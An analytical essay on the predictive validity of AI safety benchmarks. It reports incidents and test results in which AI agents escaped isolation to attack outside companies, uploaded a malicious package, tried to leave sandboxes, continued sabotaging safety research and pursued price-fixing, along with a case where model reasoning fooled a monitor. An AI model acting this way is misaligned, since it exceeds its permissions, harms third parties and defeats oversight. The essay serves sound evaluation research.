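A basketball statistic is relevant if it helps predict wins. Similarly, a safety score is relevant if it helps predict how a model behaves when people use it. Testers call this predictive validity. Measuring it requires each model's score from before release and its rate of harmful conduct afterwards. Developers publish many scores, but nobody keeps a complete count of harmful conduct after release.

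### From a pass rate to a risk

In safety engineering, a risk combines the probability of a failure with its severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few estimate either. For 166 of them, the main or only result is the share of items a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers also found that 170 test only risks the designers already knew about, and 143 rely on isolated single exchanges. They conclude that benchmarks are "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety".

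That conclusion is based on how the benchmarks are built. Yu and colleagues did not compare scores with conduct in use, so their review shows only that the predictive validity of most benchmarks is unproven. Crude benchmarks may still predict conduct, just as Marcel, which is also crude, forecasts baseball fairly well.

To bring scores closer to risk, they propose weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

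exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and request shares from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
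| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is recalculated from the formula. The published results for the bottom two rows, about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, don't match their inputs and may have been swapped. In the recalculated figures, sexual content has seven times the failure rate of self-harm but about 800 times the exposure.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, which a test of predictive validity would have to show. It also leaves out severity, even though one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many bad answers about sex.

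In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation attributed 59% of teenagers' use to OpenAI's service and 3% to Anthropic's. A regulator concerned with total harm needs this usage-weighted figure, but most of the gap reflects popularity and so shouldn't affect a school's choice between the two models.

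### One model in different products

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that even a perfect test of a model would leave its conduct in use undetermined. They write that conduct as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (including the system prompt, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, such as who uses the product and who oversees it. Suppose two medical services use the same weights. Asked about a drug interaction, one returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. A test of the weights gives both services the same score.

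They also ran an experiment with three models and four scaffolds, in which raters scored 180 transcripts without knowing the scaffold. One measure, from 0 to 2, was how well a response helped the user check it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o scored almost the same without a prompt asking for such help (0.42 and 0.33), but adding the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 2.00 and left GPT-4o at 0.33.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 contains a similar result about a more serious failure. Professional attackers hid instructions in web pages that the models visited. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With the safeguards that Anthropic's products then used, the rates were 6.5% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. A customer who relied on the rates without safeguards would have thought the models were about equally safe.

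The most serious objection to the argument is that every product is different, so only tests of the model alone can be run at scale, repeated elsewhere and used to compare laboratories. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the need for comparison but reply that current practice often puts it ahead of validity. They propose running every model under the same few fixed scaffolds and reporting a profile of results instead of one score.

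This would help, though a customer whose product uses a different scaffold would still have to extrapolate. The formula shows that a model's score can't determine its conduct in use, but this is a weaker result than the paper's title may suggest, because a score can still help to predict that conduct. A hitter's results also depend on teammates and ballparks, yet forecasts from the hitter's own record are still useful. A change of scaffold harms predictions most when it changes the models' ranking, as it did with the web attacks, instead of shifting all their scores together.

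### The break-ins of summer 2026

Two sets of incidents offer a rough check on the scores. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside evaluators with access to the transcripts, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A test that scores one agent at a time can't measure what they did together, which included reaching milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

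Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a separate case from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions.

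These incidents are a poor sample of ordinary use because they happened during tests, and the Claude models were running without the safeguards that customers get. But nobody had planned the attacks on outside organisations, and they did real damage.

### What the earlier scores showed

The overall score did not predict this misalignment. In the June audit, which ran about 2,900 sessions per model, Mythos 5 scored better overall than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

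After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to see which models would behave similarly. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Another set of tasks, unrelated to hacking, could be finished only by crossing the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
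|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had scored better than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in the June audit, but they did worst of the five in the hacking exercise. In the sandbox tasks, Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 did second worst.

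The two simulations also rank the models differently. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the columns is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to say much, since even if they were unrelated to one another, this result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.70 to 0.70. But the table gives no evidence that a single recklessness score would have ranked the models correctly in both simulations.

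Anthropic is cautious about the ranking. The auditor in these simulations actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a model may correctly conclude that its surroundings are fake. The real incidents can't settle the ranking either. They involved seven runs, four of them by Opus 4.7 on the same exercise, and calculating rates would require knowing how many runs each model had with internet access.

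Some narrower results in the June card did point in the right direction:

- In a test of destructive actions during coding, Mythos 5 did more damage than Opus 4.8 and bypassed safeguards more often.
- The AI Security Institute gave models a record in which they appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 carried on in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8.
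- In a simulated vending machine business run by Andon Labs, the model called price-fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", and then pursued it.

The last result closely resembles the reasoning in the PyPI incident. Anthropic had also warned in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its best-aligned model to date could take concerning actions to get around obstacles. But the June audit alone scored several dozen kinds of behaviour, so some of its measures will seem to have predicted almost any incident. The narrower results would be better evidence of predictive validity if someone had said in June which of them would matter.

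### A warning within the noise

Before release, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first had practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual run-to-run variance. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

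Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

As Bill James warned about baseball, a difference too small for a test to detect may still be real. When the noise is as large as the gap between two versions of a model, running the test more times, or testing for what one version's training omitted, would be more useful than treating the versions as equal.

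### When tests stop a release

Alignment tests can change a decision even if nobody has shown what they predict. Anthropic accepted slightly worse scores to get a more usable model, but a developer could also shelve a model that scored badly.

Withholding a model because of its safety scores would show that the developer took the scores seriously, but not that they were right. A model that never reaches customers has no record of conduct with them to check the scores against, just as a player cut before the season leaves the club no games by which to judge its decision.

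Such decisions also make good tests look less predictive. Suppose the correlation between scores and later conduct would be 0.5 across all finished models, but developers release only the half with the better scores. Among the released models, the correlation would fall to about 0.33, because their scores are closer together.

### Why rare failures are hard to predict

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one session out of 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 sessions contains no such failure is

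(1 − 0.00001)^1,000 = 0.99

If a model fails in one of every 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions will find no failures 99% of the time. After n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.3%. A service with a million sessions a day would have about ten failures a day at the true rate and 3,000 at the upper limit. A test would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

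Ranking models is harder still. If one model fails an average of once per 100,000 sessions and another fails ten times as often, both will complete 1,000 sessions each without a failure about 90% of the time. An evaluator would need about 2.3 million sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of one and two in 100,000.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. If the incidents were independent, the data would be compatible with rates from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. One incident spanned four runs, so six runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The search covered several models and only hacking exercises, so none of these figures is a rate for one model or for ordinary use.

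Evaluators can avoid running hundreds of thousands of sessions by creating the conditions in which a failure is likely. The rate in use is then

rate = sum over conditions of (chance of the condition × chance of failure in it)

The simulated hacking exercise estimates how often Mythos 5 fails under one condition. The model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Anthropic says it can't tell how often the necessary conditions arise in use. If they arise in one session out of 50,000, Mythos 5 would fail in about one session out of 61,000. If they arise in one out of 500, it would fail in about one out of 610.

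Evaluators can also test only the conditions they think of. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Running its existing scenarios ten times as often would not have covered that case.

### Tests built from real use

Tests built from real sessions can include conditions that test designers didn't think of. For its June card, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as altering a live database. It cut each record just before the harmful step and let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated copy of the environment. Another model then rated what they did.

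The researchers picked sessions that had ended badly, so a model is more likely to act destructively in a session it began itself. Anthropic reduced this bias by averaging over sessions from several models. The method still covers only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed.

The same card allows a small comparison between test and use. In the test, Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively. Anthropic also monitored most of its internal traffic, where Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), a rate similar to Mythos Preview's. The two results agree, but one pair of models can't establish a correlation, and the test and the monitoring measured slightly different behaviours. The monitored traffic also mixed evaluations with ordinary work.

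A violation rate can also mislead readers who overlook its unit. If exactly 0.01% of completions contained a violation, a session with 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

Counts from real use also depend on the monitor that produces them. One of Anthropic's monitors, when run on the PyPI incident, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A model that rationalises well could therefore wrongly appear safe both in a test and in use, and the two results would agree.

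Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that measures such as clicks, retention and task completion show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether it serves its users safely. On this view, watching how their products perform doesn't give companies the evidence, though some may feel that it does.

### A study that could establish predictive validity

A convincing study would start before the models were released. The researchers would record every model's scores and state which score should predict which kind of conduct, so that they couldn't later pick whichever measure in a long system card happened to fit.

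The outcome should be common enough to estimate its rate, such as an agent taking an action the user had not authorised. If this happens in one in 1,000 sessions, a random sample of 100,000 sessions per model would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Reviewers would judge the actions without seeing the model's name or its reasoning. Severe incidents would be too rare for the main analysis, but a record of them could show whether models that often overstep in small ways also cause more serious harm. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically.

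Customers choose different models for different work, and a model that is popular with programmers has more chances to delete files. A difference in conduct between models could therefore reflect the tasks they were given. To avoid this, the study would need to assign similar tasks to the models at random, under the same scaffold and safeguards.

The safety score should then beat a simple forecast, as baseball projection systems have to beat Marcel. A reasonable baseline would combine the model's general ability with the rate at which the developer's previous release took unauthorised actions. If adding the safety score did not improve the forecast, a customer could do without it. The researchers would fit the forecast on one set of releases and test it on the next.

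The main obstacle is the small number of models. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between safety scores and conduct outside the test, with 80% probability, takes about 29 unrelated models. If developers release only the better-scoring half and the correlation among released models falls to 0.33, detecting it takes about 70. Including models that developers use internally but don't release would reduce this problem.

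Companies would also have to share their records. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for its investigation, so outside access is possible. But those transcripts came from tests, and a random sample of customers' sessions would raise privacy problems that test transcripts do not.
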